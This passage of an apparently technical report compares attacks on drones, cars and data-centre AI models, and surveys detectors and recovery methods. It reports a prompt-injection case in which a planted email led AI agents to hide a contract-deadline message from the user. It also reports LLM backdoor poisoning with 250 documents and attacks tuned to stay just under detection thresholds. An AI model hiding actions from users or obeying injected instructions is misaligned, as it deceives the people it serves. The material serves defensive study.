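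| How soon can a person intervene? | Before the answer takes effect, if someone checks it | In seconds by radio, or perhaps half an hour on the spot | In seconds by radio, but on the spot only after it lands |

### Who can reach the input

An attacker can reach a data-centre model from anywhere, sometimes without an account. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 leading models. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker had planted a marketing email with instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

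In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

Even a 0.5% success rate means about one success in 200 attempts, and sending 200 emails costs almost nothing. Someone who holds up a sign to a passing drone may get only one attempt. The attacker can compensate by practicing on the same model beforehand, as Burbano and colleagues assume in CHAI.

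*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, classifies attacks on models by what the attacker controls. The last column of the table below applies its main categories to a drone.

| What the attacker controls | Attacks that depend on it | Where the attacker would get it for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Model theft, membership inference, evasion without knowledge of the parameters | A purchased copy of the drone, or the remote service it uses |
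| Training data | Poisoning, and backdoors if the attacker can also show the model a trigger | The suppliers of images and labels |
| Model parameters or source code | Model poisoning, some backdoors | The software supply chain or a maintenance workshop |
| The input itself, or documents the model reads | Evasion, indirect prompt injection | The scene in front of the camera |

An attacker who queries or trains a model can carry out much of the attack without going near a drone. But evasion, sign-based injection and backdoor triggers still require someone to put an object in the drone's view.

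The taxonomy leaves attacks on the platform around a model to ordinary cybersecurity, so it has no category for jamming, forged commands or sound that shakes a gyroscope. Feeding a false satellite position to a navigation model is a borderline case, because the attacker uses a radio signal to alter the model's input. An operator who relied on this taxonomy alone would miss most of the ways to attack a drone, including attacks from distant transmitters that can reach it because of its height.

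### What counts as a safe stop

A data-centre service can pass an uncertain case to a person and wait. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing websites that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 that someone had altered to deceive the detector. An uncertain page can stay in the queue for an hour without much harm.

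A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres per hour stops in about 2 seconds and 14 metres. Once stopped, it needs no energy, position estimate or working camera to stay where it is.

A driverless car can still cause trouble by stopping. A power cut on 20 December 2025 switched off traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but a surge in requests for human confirmation caused delays. The taxis blocked traffic, which could be serious if an ambulance needed to pass. A car that stops on a motorway may also be hit from behind.

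A multicopter has to spend energy to stay in the air. If its motors stop at height *h*, and air resistance is small enough to ignore, it reaches the ground after

**t = √(2h ÷ g)**

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. From 60 metres, roughly the height at which the two Amazon drones cut their motors, the fall takes about 3.5 seconds. The drone hits the ground at 34 metres per second, or 123 kilometres per hour. Air resistance would lengthen the fall somewhat and reduce the speed.

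The safe alternative is a controlled descent. Descending from 60 metres at 2 metres per second takes 30 seconds, and a rate controller that runs 400 times a second runs 12,000 times during the descent. The drone also needs a usable estimate of its height and a clear place to land.

When a drone detects bad sensor data, landing is a weaker fail-safe than braking is for a car. The drone must keep using its sensors until it touches down, and the attack may continue throughout the descent, whereas a car no longer needs its sensors once it has stopped.

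### How long there is to react

A drone whose motors restart during a fall still needs room to slow down. If it is upright and its motors can produce thrust equal to twice its weight, half of that thrust cancels gravity and the other half slows the drone as quickly as gravity sped it up. It must therefore regain power before it has fallen halfway to the ground.

| Starting height | Time to reach the ground | Latest time to regain power | Speed at impact without recovery |
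|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.4 s | 1.0 s | 50 km/h |
| 60 m | 3.5 s | 2.5 s | 123 km/h |
| 120 m | 4.9 s | 3.5 s | 175 km/h |

Researchers commonly use 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard. A pilot who took that long would use up all the time available to recover a drone from 60 metres. From 10 metres, only automatic software could respond in time.

Total loss of power is the extreme case, though, and some attacks on cars leave even less time. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, studied OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that uses a camera and a learned model to keep a car in its lane. They designed road patches with markings that looked like dirt but made the model detect a lane bending to one side.

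The system limits how fast the steering can change, so at 72 kilometres per hour one misread picture moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next picture arrives. The patch therefore has to mislead the model in many successive pictures. Each steering error changes the camera's next view, so Sato and colleagues used a model of the car's motion to predict those later views.

In 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average, too fast for an attentive driver with a 2.5-second reaction time to respond. The team also fed the recorded effects of the attack into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials even with automatic emergency braking on. These trials tested the collision and the braking system, but not whether a patch on a real road would have produced the same steering.

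Cars and drones both have closed control loops that an attacker can exploit. A drone does not always have less time to respond, because a slow drift in its satellite-derived position leaves much more time than a deceptive patch on the road leaves a driver.

An attacker can't simply reuse the car method on a drone because, according to Xie and colleagues, the motion model for the road patch does not fit aerial tracking. A car moves where its wheels point, and its camera stays at almost the same height above the road. A tracking drone can climb, tilt, move sideways and change its distance from the pattern. FlyTrap's shrinking box is a different design that can handle at least the change in distance, so the drone's freer motion makes the attack harder to design but does not prevent it.

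### How much power and computing a defence may use

A defence that is easy to run in a data centre can be impractical in flight. Randomized smoothing, for example, protects an image classifier by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the classifier's most common answer. Suppose it uses 100 copies and each takes 20 milliseconds. A data centre can process them at the same time on many chips. A drone that processes them one at a time would need 2 seconds, and at 15 metres per second it would fly 30 metres before it had an answer.

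Extra hardware also shortens the flight. The ideal power needed to hover increases with weight to the power of 1.5, so 10% more weight requires about 15% more power. If a 1-kilogram drone can hover for 20 minutes on 100 watts, adding a 100-gram defence computer that draws 10 watts raises the total power to about 125 watts and cuts the flight time to 16 minutes. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres draws 7,500 watts at 50 kilometres per hour, so the same computer would reduce its range by about 0.1%.

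Attackers can also exploit these limits. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, in which specially chosen inputs make a model use more energy or take longer to answer. In a data centre, such an attack may raise the bill or slow the service. On a drone, the delay can matter more than the energy because the aircraft keeps moving while the model runs.

Some defences are practical despite a drone's limits on weight and power. The message checks described earlier add very little weight and use very little power, and a simple restriction on the commands a model can issue may need no new hardware. Weight and power matter most for defences that run a large model several times or need another sensor.

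### How far the system depends on satellites

Driverless cars also use satellite navigation, but they usually have another source of position to compare it with. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested spoofing against the positioning software of Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Like a drone's state estimator, the software uses a Kalman filter to combine inertial and satellite readings. It also matches lidar scans of the surroundings to a detailed map, which gives it a second estimate of its absolute position.

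The second source limits the influence of a false signal. When two sensors measure the same position independently, the filter weights each in inverse proportion to its variance. If the typical error is 10 centimetres for lidar and 30 for satellite navigation, the satellite reading gets a tenth of the weight. A false shift of 1 metre in the satellite reading then moves the estimate only 10 centimetres. In the earlier hovering example, nothing else measured position, so the estimate eventually moved by the full false shift.

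Shen and colleagues found that lidar does help. In 71% of cases, even the most effective attack they could calculate moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres. Forcing the car off the road takes an error of more than 90 centimetres, and putting it in the oncoming lane takes about 2.4 metres.

The exceptions occurred when the filter's estimate was unusually uncertain, for example because of sensor noise. If the lidar's typical error in the calculation above rises to 90 centimetres, the satellite reading gets nine-tenths of the weight. The false position can then pull the estimate so far off that the filter rejects the genuine lidar readings as errors.

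Given up to two minutes and the best settings for each drive, an attack that waited for such moments could force the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane in at least 91.3%. It took less than 35 seconds on average. With settings chosen from earlier trials instead, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, respectively. All these figures come from six recorded drives. A real attacker would have to follow the car closely and track its position accurately.

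Most small drones have no comparable second source of position. At 100 metres, a lightweight lidar may have nothing within range except the ground below, and few areas have suitable maps. Matching camera images to a map is much less accurate than the car's lidar. If the camera position has a typical error of 10 metres and the satellite position 0.8 metres, a filter would give the camera position less than 1% of the satellite position's weight. The camera is therefore more useful for flagging a large disagreement with the satellite position than for improving the average.

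A model running in a data centre doesn't need data about its own location. The data centre may use satellite signals to set its clocks, but losing them would not by itself change how the model processes an image.

### What an attacker gains by capturing it

A drone is easier to capture than a car, and a net or a forced landing may be enough. Xie and colleagues treat capture as a goal in its own right because it lets the attacker take the drone apart and perhaps identify its pilot.

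An attacker who only wants to study the model can buy the same product. Xie et al. and Sato et al. both assume that the attacker does this, so on this point a consumer drone and a car are equally exposed. Capturing a drone also gives the attacker that drone's data and keys, and any model that the manufacturer doesn't sell openly.

A model in a data centre is better protected against copying than one on a captured drone. The data-centre model's owner can limit how many queries each customer sends and look for suspicious patterns, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can get around both measures. Someone who has captured a drone can run its model as often as the hardware allows and measure the electromagnetic signals from the processor. Researchers have used such signals to reconstruct simple neural networks.

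### How soon a person can intervene

A remote assistant can contact a driverless car within seconds. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo relies on about 70 remote assistants, whose connections have average delays of about 150 milliseconds in the United States and 250 milliseconds abroad. The assistants advise the driving software but do not control the car directly.

Physical help takes longer. In August 2025, a Waymo car got stuck near a roadside fire in Redwood City, California. According to Blasting News, a police officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. The car could stay where it was until then, but a drone with 20 minutes of battery left would have come down about 10 minutes earlier.

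A drone's pilot can intervene immediately if the command link works and the pilot can tell what is wrong. When the drone is in sight, the pilot may see it drifting even if the map shows it in the right place. Beyond visual range, the pilot depends on the drone's own reports and video. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final US rule for routine flights beyond visual range was still under government review ahead of a 7 December 2026 deadline. If the rule expands such flights, more drones will depend on remote staff who cannot see them.

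An attack on a whole area could also overwhelm those staff, as the San Francisco power cut did. Waymo has more than 2,500 cars, or roughly 36 for each remote assistant. Suppose a drone company had the same ratio and jamming disrupted navigation for 36 aircraft at once. If one assistant needed a minute for each, the last would wait 35 minutes, much longer than a 20-minute battery would last. The drones would need to be able to land automatically, without an assistant.

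Human control does not guarantee safety either. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while remote operators were driving, with no reported attack in either case. One operator sped up and drove onto a kerb and into a metal fence. The other hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour (14 kilometres per hour).

Oversight of a data-centre model depends on whether anyone checks an answer before it takes effect. In the prompt-injection competition, successful attacks often left no clue in the final answer, so a person who could have intervened at any time might have had no reason to.

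### Do the differences survive the objections?

Cars share most of a drone's sensors and also use sensor fusion and closed-loop control. The experiments by Shen and Sato show that car software can fail in similar ways. But a multicopter needs a gyroscope to stay upright, and a false rotation reading can tip it over in about a second. The same error may disturb a car's position estimate, but the wheels still support the car.

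Many of the other differences are matters of degree. A large cargo drone can carry lidar and a powerful computer, while a small delivery robot on a pavement may have a tight power limit. Some aircraft also have more time after losing power. A fixed-wing drone that travels 10 metres forward for every metre it descends can glide 600 metres from a height of 60 metres, if its controls still work. Crewed helicopters also need to keep flying until they land, so the problem comes from flight rather than the lack of a pilot on board.

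Drones and ground-based systems can differ only in degree, and the difference can still decide the outcome. Waiting 30 minutes for help is inconvenient for a stationary car, but a small drone cannot stay in the air that long. A 2-second delay in a defence may be harmless in a document service but unacceptable when an aircraft is approaching a wall.

A stronger objection to treating drones separately is that they increasingly use the same models as ground systems. Burbano and colleagues designed signs that misled models for both drones and cars. A drone that calls a general model in a data centre can also inherit problems from that model's training.

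Creating those problems may take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size they tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

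Souly and colleagues tested text models with a simple harmful output, not drones choosing landing sites. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The results still suggest that an operator can't assume a large training set has diluted any poison. A small detector trained only on the operator's own images avoids poisoned data from the public web, though it still depends on suppliers.

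Using a remote model also means that the drone has to keep flying while it waits for an answer, even when the data-centre service is right to withhold a doubtful one. At 15 metres per second, the drone covers 75 metres during a 5-second wait. The remote model provides more computing power for defences, but the drone can use it only while the link works.

Height and open sky help a drone in other ways. A position error of 50 centimetres can bring a car close to the edge of its lane but usually makes no difference to a drone far from any obstacle. Height also makes small printed patterns harder for the drone's camera to resolve and gives the drone more time to recover from a loss of power, although doubling that time requires four times the height.

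Drones still share the sky with crewed aircraft, however. Under the proposed US rule, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, according to AVweb. A government audit found gaps in planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. Every drone also has to descend eventually, and near the ground there are more obstacles, a printed pattern looks larger, and there is less time to recover from a fall.

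Two differences hold up best against these objections. A multicopter cannot stop safely in the air without power and working control, and its battery limits how long it can wait for help. Dependence on satellites and limited computing remain serious problems for small drones, but less so for larger, better-equipped ones. All three systems largely share the weaknesses of learned models.

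## Detecting an attack in flight and recovering from it

A drone's software has to detect an attack in flight and then keep the aircraft under control. A more sensitive detector catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, and on a drone a false alarm can end in a forced landing.

### The innovation test

Most autopilots already have one detector, the statistical test on the innovation. It compares the innovation with the size that normal errors would produce:

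**score = innovation² ÷ expected variance of the innovation**

The expected variance is *P + R*, the variance of the prediction plus that of the measurement. For a horizontal position, the software adds the north–south and east–west scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that they alone push this total above *x* is *e* to the power of −*x*/2. That chance is 1% when *x* is 9.21, so a filter that accepts 99% of genuine readings uses 9.21 as its limit.

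Suppose the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction. A sudden 10-metre jump scores 100 ÷ 4 = 25, and the filter rejects it. Normal errors would produce a score that high only about once in 270,000 readings. A 0.5-metre step scores 0.06 and passes. A jump in one direction has to exceed about 6 metres to fail the test.

The test also rejects 1% of genuine readings, or one every 20 seconds if the receiver delivers five a second. This is harmless because the filter skips the rejected reading and uses the next. The same error rate would be too high if every rejection made the drone land.

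A patient attacker can move the position in small steps. Suppose the receiver delivers one reading a second, each false position is 0.5 metres further east than the last, and the filter's gain is 0.2. The estimate follows the false position but lags behind it. The lag stops growing when the filter's correction, a fifth of the innovation, equals the 0.5-metre step, so the innovation settles at 2.5 metres and the score at about 1.6. After a minute the estimate is about 28 metres wrong, and the filter has accepted nearly every reading.

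### Adding up small disagreements

A cumulative-sum test can catch a slow drift because it remembers earlier disagreements. This is the CUSUM method that Tibaldo and colleagues used against their synchronized transmitters. For errors in one direction, a simple version is:

**new sum = old sum + (difference ÷ typical error) − 0.5, or zero if that is negative**

The 0.5 allows for normal errors and keeps the sum near zero when nothing is wrong. The software raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

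Applied to the innovation, this test would catch the 0.5-metre drift, but the attacker could slow the drift to 0.1 metres a second. The innovation would then settle at 0.5 metres, a quarter of its standard deviation, and the allowance would cancel it. The test works better against a reference that the attacker cannot move. Suppose the drone matches its camera images to a map once a second with a typical error of 10 metres, and the alarm threshold is 10. Leaving random noise aside, the results are:

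| Drift of the false position | Innovation settles at | False shift after 5 minutes | Alarm from the cumulative sum | False shift at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m per second | 2.5 m | 150 m | After 30 s | 15 m |
| 0.1 m per second | 0.5 m | 30 m | After 95 s | 9.5 m |

The slower attack triggers the alarm later but does less damage. A test that checked each camera comparison separately, with a limit of three standard deviations, would not detect the faster drift until the shift reached 30 metres, after a minute.

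Lowering the alarm threshold from 10 to 5 would catch the faster drift after 24 seconds instead of 30, but normal errors would then trigger a false alarm about every 16 minutes in each direction instead of about every 39 hours. The higher threshold is worth the extra six seconds. The real false-alarm rate would probably be higher than calculated, because the calculation treats camera errors as independent, whereas an outdated map can cause the same error in many images in a row.

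The allowance also means that a steady shift of less than 5 metres never builds up in the sum, so an attacker could hold the drone that far off course for the whole flight. An error of that size hardly matters at cruising height, but it is enough to make the drone miss a landing pad.

### Predicting how the aircraft should respond

Many small drones have no map to check their sensor readings against, but the laws of motion provide a check that applies to every drone. If the autopilot requests a 10-degree tilt, the aircraft should reach it in a predictable way, and a gyroscope reading far from the prediction suggests a fault or an attack.

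Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, turned this idea into a detector based on control invariants, which are equations that should hold whenever the vehicle behaves normally:

**next state = A × state + B × target**

**expected output = C × state + D × target**

For a quadcopter's roll, the target is the angle the autopilot requests and the output is the angle the aircraft should have. *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are sets of numbers that depend on the aircraft's weight, shape and control settings. The researchers started with the general equations for a quadcopter and found these numbers from recorded flights. About five flights were enough for one of their drones.

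The detector adds up the differences between the expected and measured angles over a short window. For an IRIS+ drone, the window was 2.6 seconds and the alarm threshold was 91 degrees of accumulated error. At the end of each window, the software resets the sum to zero and restarts the model from the measured state. A gust of wind can therefore cause a brief error without triggering an alarm.

Choi and colleagues tested the detector on 11 vehicles, four real and seven simulated, including ground rovers. It caught every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds, and slowed the control program by less than 2.3%. This detection speed leaves some time to recover from a false rotation. But the team simulated the attacks by altering data inside the vehicles' software, without using real sound or radio interference.

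The detector raised no false alarms in 220 normal missions, 20 per vehicle. That is encouraging, but still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4%.

The equations fit only one combination of aircraft and autopilot. When Choi and colleagues applied the model for an IRIS+ running PX4 to the same aircraft running ArduPilot, the prediction errors were substantial. A delivery drone also becomes lighter when it releases its parcel, so they suggest preparing a separate model for each load.

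A model of roll is also a poor detector of slow satellite spoofing. The autopilot commands a gentle roll towards the wrong place and the drone follows, so the expected and measured roll angles agree.

Resetting the sum creates another weakness, because small errors never build up from one window to the next. SAVIOR, a detector that Quinonez and colleagues published in 2020, combines nonlinear equations of motion with a cumulative sum that carries over. It still needs an allowance and a threshold, and an attacker who knows them can try to stay below both.

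### Attacks that stay under the threshold

In *Out of Control*, Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019) measured how far an attacker could push a vehicle off course without setting off such detectors. They tested control invariants and a detector based on the innovation, separately and together. Their attack kept the accumulated error in each window just below the threshold. With both detectors running, a real drone finished 8 metres off course on a 50-metre flight. In a simulated 5-kilometre flight, the deviation exceeded 100 metres, enough to take a parcel to the wrong street.

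Attacks were harder to detect when the drone changed flight mode. When the real drone switched from cruising to landing, the model's prediction of its roll was wrong by up to 11 degrees even without an attack. A detector must tolerate errors that large or raise a false alarm at every landing. In simulation, the researchers crashed a drone by attacking during this switch. In another test, a drone did not respond to the order to land and kept climbing.

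These results assume an attacker who has malicious code on the vehicle, can alter sensor data precisely, and can work out the detection threshold from recorded missions. Someone aiming a loudspeaker at a gyroscope has far less control. Choi and colleagues argue that an outsider who doesn't know what the autopilot is requesting will produce readings that don't fit the model. Someone spoofing satellite signals comes closer to the assumed level of control, because they can make the false position drift slowly enough to pass the autopilot's checks.

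Tighter thresholds reduce the damage. In a simulation with the much lower threshold that Choi and colleagues had found for a different quadcopter, the drone deviated by 4 metres over 50 metres. But wind and sensor noise limit how low the threshold can go. Dash and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each flight mode, so that the loose limit needed for landing does not apply to the whole flight.

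### Replacing the readings of an attacked sensor

After an alarm, the software has to identify the sensor giving false readings and fly without it. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) presents a method called DeLorean, which keeps a record of the vehicle's recent states. When a detector raises an alarm, DeLorean works out which sensor is responsible and retrieves a state recorded before the attack. Starting from that state, it uses a model of the vehicle's motion to calculate what the sensor should be reading. It substitutes these values for the false readings and continues to use the other sensors.

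This works best if the alarm comes quickly. In the cumulative-sum example, the alarm came 30 seconds after the drift began. A record of the last 15 seconds would contain only false positions, so the software would restart from one of them. The substitute readings also become less accurate with time, for the same reason that inertial navigation drifts after jamming.

Recovery is much easier when another sensor measures the same quantity. If someone attacks the barometer, the software can still calculate height from the satellite receiver and the motion camera.

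Replacing the readings does not guarantee a safe flight. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) combined DeLorean's reconstructed readings with the drone's ordinary controller, which tends to overcorrect under attack. The vehicles recovered in only 45.8% of simulated missions.

Some earlier methods also replace the controller's commands, but mainly to prevent an immediate crash. In one simulation, a drone using such a method survived an attack on its gyroscope, then continued at 15 metres, below its permitted minimum of 25 metres. After a satellite spoofing attack, the same method kept the drone in the air but let it cross its geofence. This might not matter over open ground, but between buildings it could still cause a crash.

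### Recovery that respects the flight rules

The 2024 paper's method, SpecGuard, switches to a second controller after an alarm. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train this controller to follow 12 flight rules, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles, between 10 and 20 metres high and inside the geofence. The reward changed gradually as the vehicle approached a limit, so the controller could learn to turn away early. A simpler version, with a reward based only on passing or failing each rule, broke about 25% of the rules even without an attack, while the gradual version broke none.

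Training then continued against a simulated attacker that varied the strength and timing of its attacks. The controller received reconstructed readings, which kept the errors small enough for it to learn. A version trained without the reconstructed readings broke five times as many rules under attack.

The researchers counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle completed its mission within 5 metres of the final waypoint without crashing or stalling.

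| Test | SpecGuard | Five earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, abrupt attacks | 92.1% | 37.5–46% |
| Simulation, stealthy attacks | 90.4% | 17–43% |
| Real drone, 20 flights | 90% | Not compared |
| Real ground rover, 20 runs | 100% | Not compared |

SpecGuard had no collisions in these tests, even when it failed to reach the waypoint. With the earlier methods, more than 80% of failed recoveries from abrupt attacks ended in a collision. For people on the ground, the difference in collisions matters more than the difference in completed missions.

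The real flights support the simulations, but there were so few that 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 68% and 99%. The researchers also injected the false readings through software, and the flights lasted only one to three minutes. In the real spoofing flight they describe in detail, the attack lasted about 10 seconds. Such a short test is little evidence of how the method would handle interference lasting hours, such as the Baltic events, because a reconstructed position cannot stay accurate for that long.

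The main tests also covered attacks on only one sensor at a time. When Dash and colleagues attacked the satellite receiver and gyroscope together, the share of cases with a broken rule rose from 13.5% to 24%. They consider simultaneous attacks difficult to carry out on a moving vehicle. However, a single attack can corrupt several sensors at once through radio noise on a shared circuit board.

SpecGuard also depends on a separate detector, and the researchers did not measure that detector's errors in this study. SpecGuard's success rates therefore don't show how often a complete system would both notice an attack and recover from it. It adds a modest processing load, about 15% of processor time on the real drone.

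### DUDE-IDS: learning what an attack looks like

Designers can train a model on recorded flights and attacks instead of writing equations for normal flight. Tufekci and Tunc (2026) did this in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* with DUDE-IDS, an intrusion detection system that runs on the companion computer and monitors MAVLink messages.

The system combines each message with the drone's current and previous flight state, such as taking off, flying a mission or landing. A command to land is normal at the end of a mission but suspicious during take-off. A long short-term memory network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, takes in 20 messages at a time and labels them as normal, satellite spoofing, altered commands, replayed commands or a flood of messages. After an alarm, the system can block the suspicious command and tell the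 flight controller to return home or land.

Tufekci and Tunc recorded about 500,000 messages in 100 to 120 minutes on a drone they had built, with ten runs each of normal flight and the four attacks. They transmitted the attacks by radio, which is more realistic than altering the data in software. The main results on a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
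| Accuracy | 98.08% |
| Precision, averaged over the labels | 96.20% |
| Estimated detection delay | 225–275 milliseconds |
| Average power with the detector running | 5.07 watts, up from 2.75 |
| Processor use | 3.5 of 4 cores |

The delay is short enough for most attacks on commands or position. The extra 2.3 watts would shorten a 20-minute flight by about 27 seconds if the drone needs 100 watts to hover. The processor load is a bigger problem, because it leaves little processing capacity for an object detector on the same computer. On a Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor, the detector used only one of four cores.

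The accuracy figure is much less convincing. Tufekci and Tunc don't report how often the system caught each attack or raised a false alarm. A program that gave the same answer every time would get exactly the published accuracy, precision and other scores if that answer were correct for 98.08% of the test data. DUDE-IDS may not have behaved that way, but only separate results for each label could rule it out.

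The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. Each group of 20 messages shares 15 with the next, and Tufekci and Tunc do not say whether they kept whole flights separate when they divided the data, so overlapping groups could appear in both sets. One trial version of the model scored 100% on the test data, and they rejected it as overfitted, meaning that it had memorised its training examples. An overfitted model should do badly on new data, so its perfect score is a reason to doubt the test.

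Even if the system really were 98% accurate, it would raise too many false alarms for the drone to act on every one. At the recorded message rate, the system makes about 15 decisions a second. If it mislabelled 2% of normal groups, it would raise a false alarm roughly every 3 seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would help, but it would lengthen the delay.

### How far to trust learned detectors

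*Artificial Intelligence Methods for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cybersecurity* (2026), a survey, lists other learned detectors with even higher scores, including several with an accuracy of 99% or more and two that reach 99.99%. One of those two used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a shared dataset of general network traffic. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a detector can tell a spoofed position from a gust of wind.

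Accuracy can also hide a serious false-alarm problem. In one experiment in the survey, a classifier was about 99% accurate but wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal traffic. MAVIDS, a detector that runs on the drone and learns only from normal flight logs, scores lower, with an F1 of about 91% for satellite spoofing and 94% for jamming. Its advantage is that it doesn't need examples of every attack in advance.

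In *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems*, Khanfor, Hamadi and colleagues (2026) list scarce data and robustness among the open problems and warn that a drone's own movement can cause false alarms on patrol flights. A detector trained on a few calm flights may therefore do worse when the weather, payload or route changes.

An attacker who has a copy of a learned detector can adjust an attack until the detector labels it as normal, much as Xie and colleagues redesigned their umbrella pattern to evade PercepGuard. Tufekci and Tunc argue that slow or varied attacks remain detectable if they make the messages and sensor data inconsistent, but they did not test an attacker who adapts to the system. Until researchers test adaptive attacks in flight, a learned detector is better used as an extra warning than as the only reason to land.

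### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector is usually wrong when it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare. Suppose someone attacks one flight in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal flights. In a million flights, the results would be:

| | Attacked flights | Normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flights with an alarm | 99 | 9,999 |

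Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are correct. Catching the one missed attack would barely change this, because nearly all the alarms come from normal flights. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one flight in 10,000.

An operator would need about 30,000 normal flights without a false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low. The error rate for each decision must be lower still, because a detector that makes 15 decisions a second makes 18,000 in a 20-minute flight. If the errors are independent, it can wrongly flag normal flight in only about one decision in 1.8 million to keep false alarms to 1% of flights.

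The answer also depends on where the drone flies. If attackers target one flight in 100, as might happen near a source of regular jamming or spoofing, half of the same detector's alarms are correct. An operator could reasonably use a stricter response there than over a farm where attacks are rare.

### When an alarm should force a landing

If every alarm led to a forced landing, the detector in the example would bring down about 101 normal flights for each attacked one. This policy reduces harm only if an undetected attack is more than about 102 times as likely to hurt someone as a forced landing is. If one forced landing in 1,000 injures someone, more than 10% of undetected attacks would have to do so. That is plausible for an attack that makes the drone tumble over a crowd, but much less plausible for one that makes it drift slowly over fields.

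A cautious first response makes false alarms less disruptive. After a suspicious satellite reading, the software could ignore the receiver for a few seconds, slow the drone and compare its position with the camera's estimate. It would then land only if a second check agreed. If the second check also caught 99% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of flights, independently of the first, about half of their joint alarms would be real attacks, and they would still catch 98% of attacks. The benefit would be much smaller if the same gust of wind could trigger both checks.

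A false gyroscope reading leaves no time for this, so the response must be safe even when the alarm is wrong. SpecGuard is promising here. Dash and colleagues deliberately triggered false alarms in 500 simulated flights, and the recovery controller broke none of the flight rules. Once the alarm ended, the ordinary controller could take over again without the drone having to land.

Attackers can also exploit automatic landing. In some of the 2019 tests, large false readings triggered the drone's fail-safe, and it landed before reaching its destination. The attack failed in its original aim, but Dash and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the same reaction to bring a drone down at a chosen place. A thief could therefore set off the detector deliberately to steal the drone's parcel.

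## Which protections carry over from cars, airliners and industrial plants

Engineers of airliners, cars and industrial plants have dealt with failing sensors and hostile networks for much longer than drone makers have, so it makes sense to borrow their protections. But a small drone's limits on weight and power make this harder. Each protection also relies on an assumption that held in the system it came from but may not hold on a drone.

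| Protection | Assumption behind it | Verdict for a small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner's triple redundancy | The copies fail independently | Carries over with changes |
| Airliner's satellite-integrity monitoring | Few satellites are wrong at once, and their errors are unrelated | Carries over for faults, fails against coordinated spoofing |
| Car's secure start-up and signed updates | A vehicle that refuses to start is safe | Carries over |
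| Car's internal network separation | Safety functions need little from exposed ones | Carries over with changes |
| Plant's zoned network | Equipment sits behind known connections | Carries over with changes |
| Plant's emergency shutdown | Removing power makes the machine safe | Fails in the air |
| Zero-trust access control | Refusing a request does no harm | Carries over with changes |
| Simplex design | The monitor knows the machine's true state | Carries over with changes |

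### Three copies and a vote

An airliner carries at least three copies of many critical sensors and computers. If one of three altitude readings differs from the other two, the software can ignore it and use the middle value. As with the landing sensors discussed earlier, this works only if the copies fail independently.

An attacker can make redundant sensors fail together. If three satellite receivers on one drone pick up the same counterfeit signals, they report the same false position, and a majority vote accepts it. Adding one good sensor may not help. If a drone has two spoofed receivers and a camera that measures position correctly, a simple majority vote rejects the camera's reading.

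Software faults can cause the same problem without an attacker. According to *GURU* (2026), experience with digital controls in nuclear plants points to software faults shared by identical copies as the main common cause of failure, and the established defence is to use different designs. Some airliners likewise use different processors or separately written software in their redundant flight computers.

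Drones can carry three inertial chips because the chips weigh very little, and some flight controllers already have them. Three different models protect better against sound attacks than three identical ones because they usually resonate at different frequencies, but they still need separate wiring to withstand radio interference. To check its position, the drone needs a different kind of sensor, such as a camera with a map, and software that treats all its satellite receivers as one source when comparing position readings.

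### Integrity monitoring and the coordinated lie

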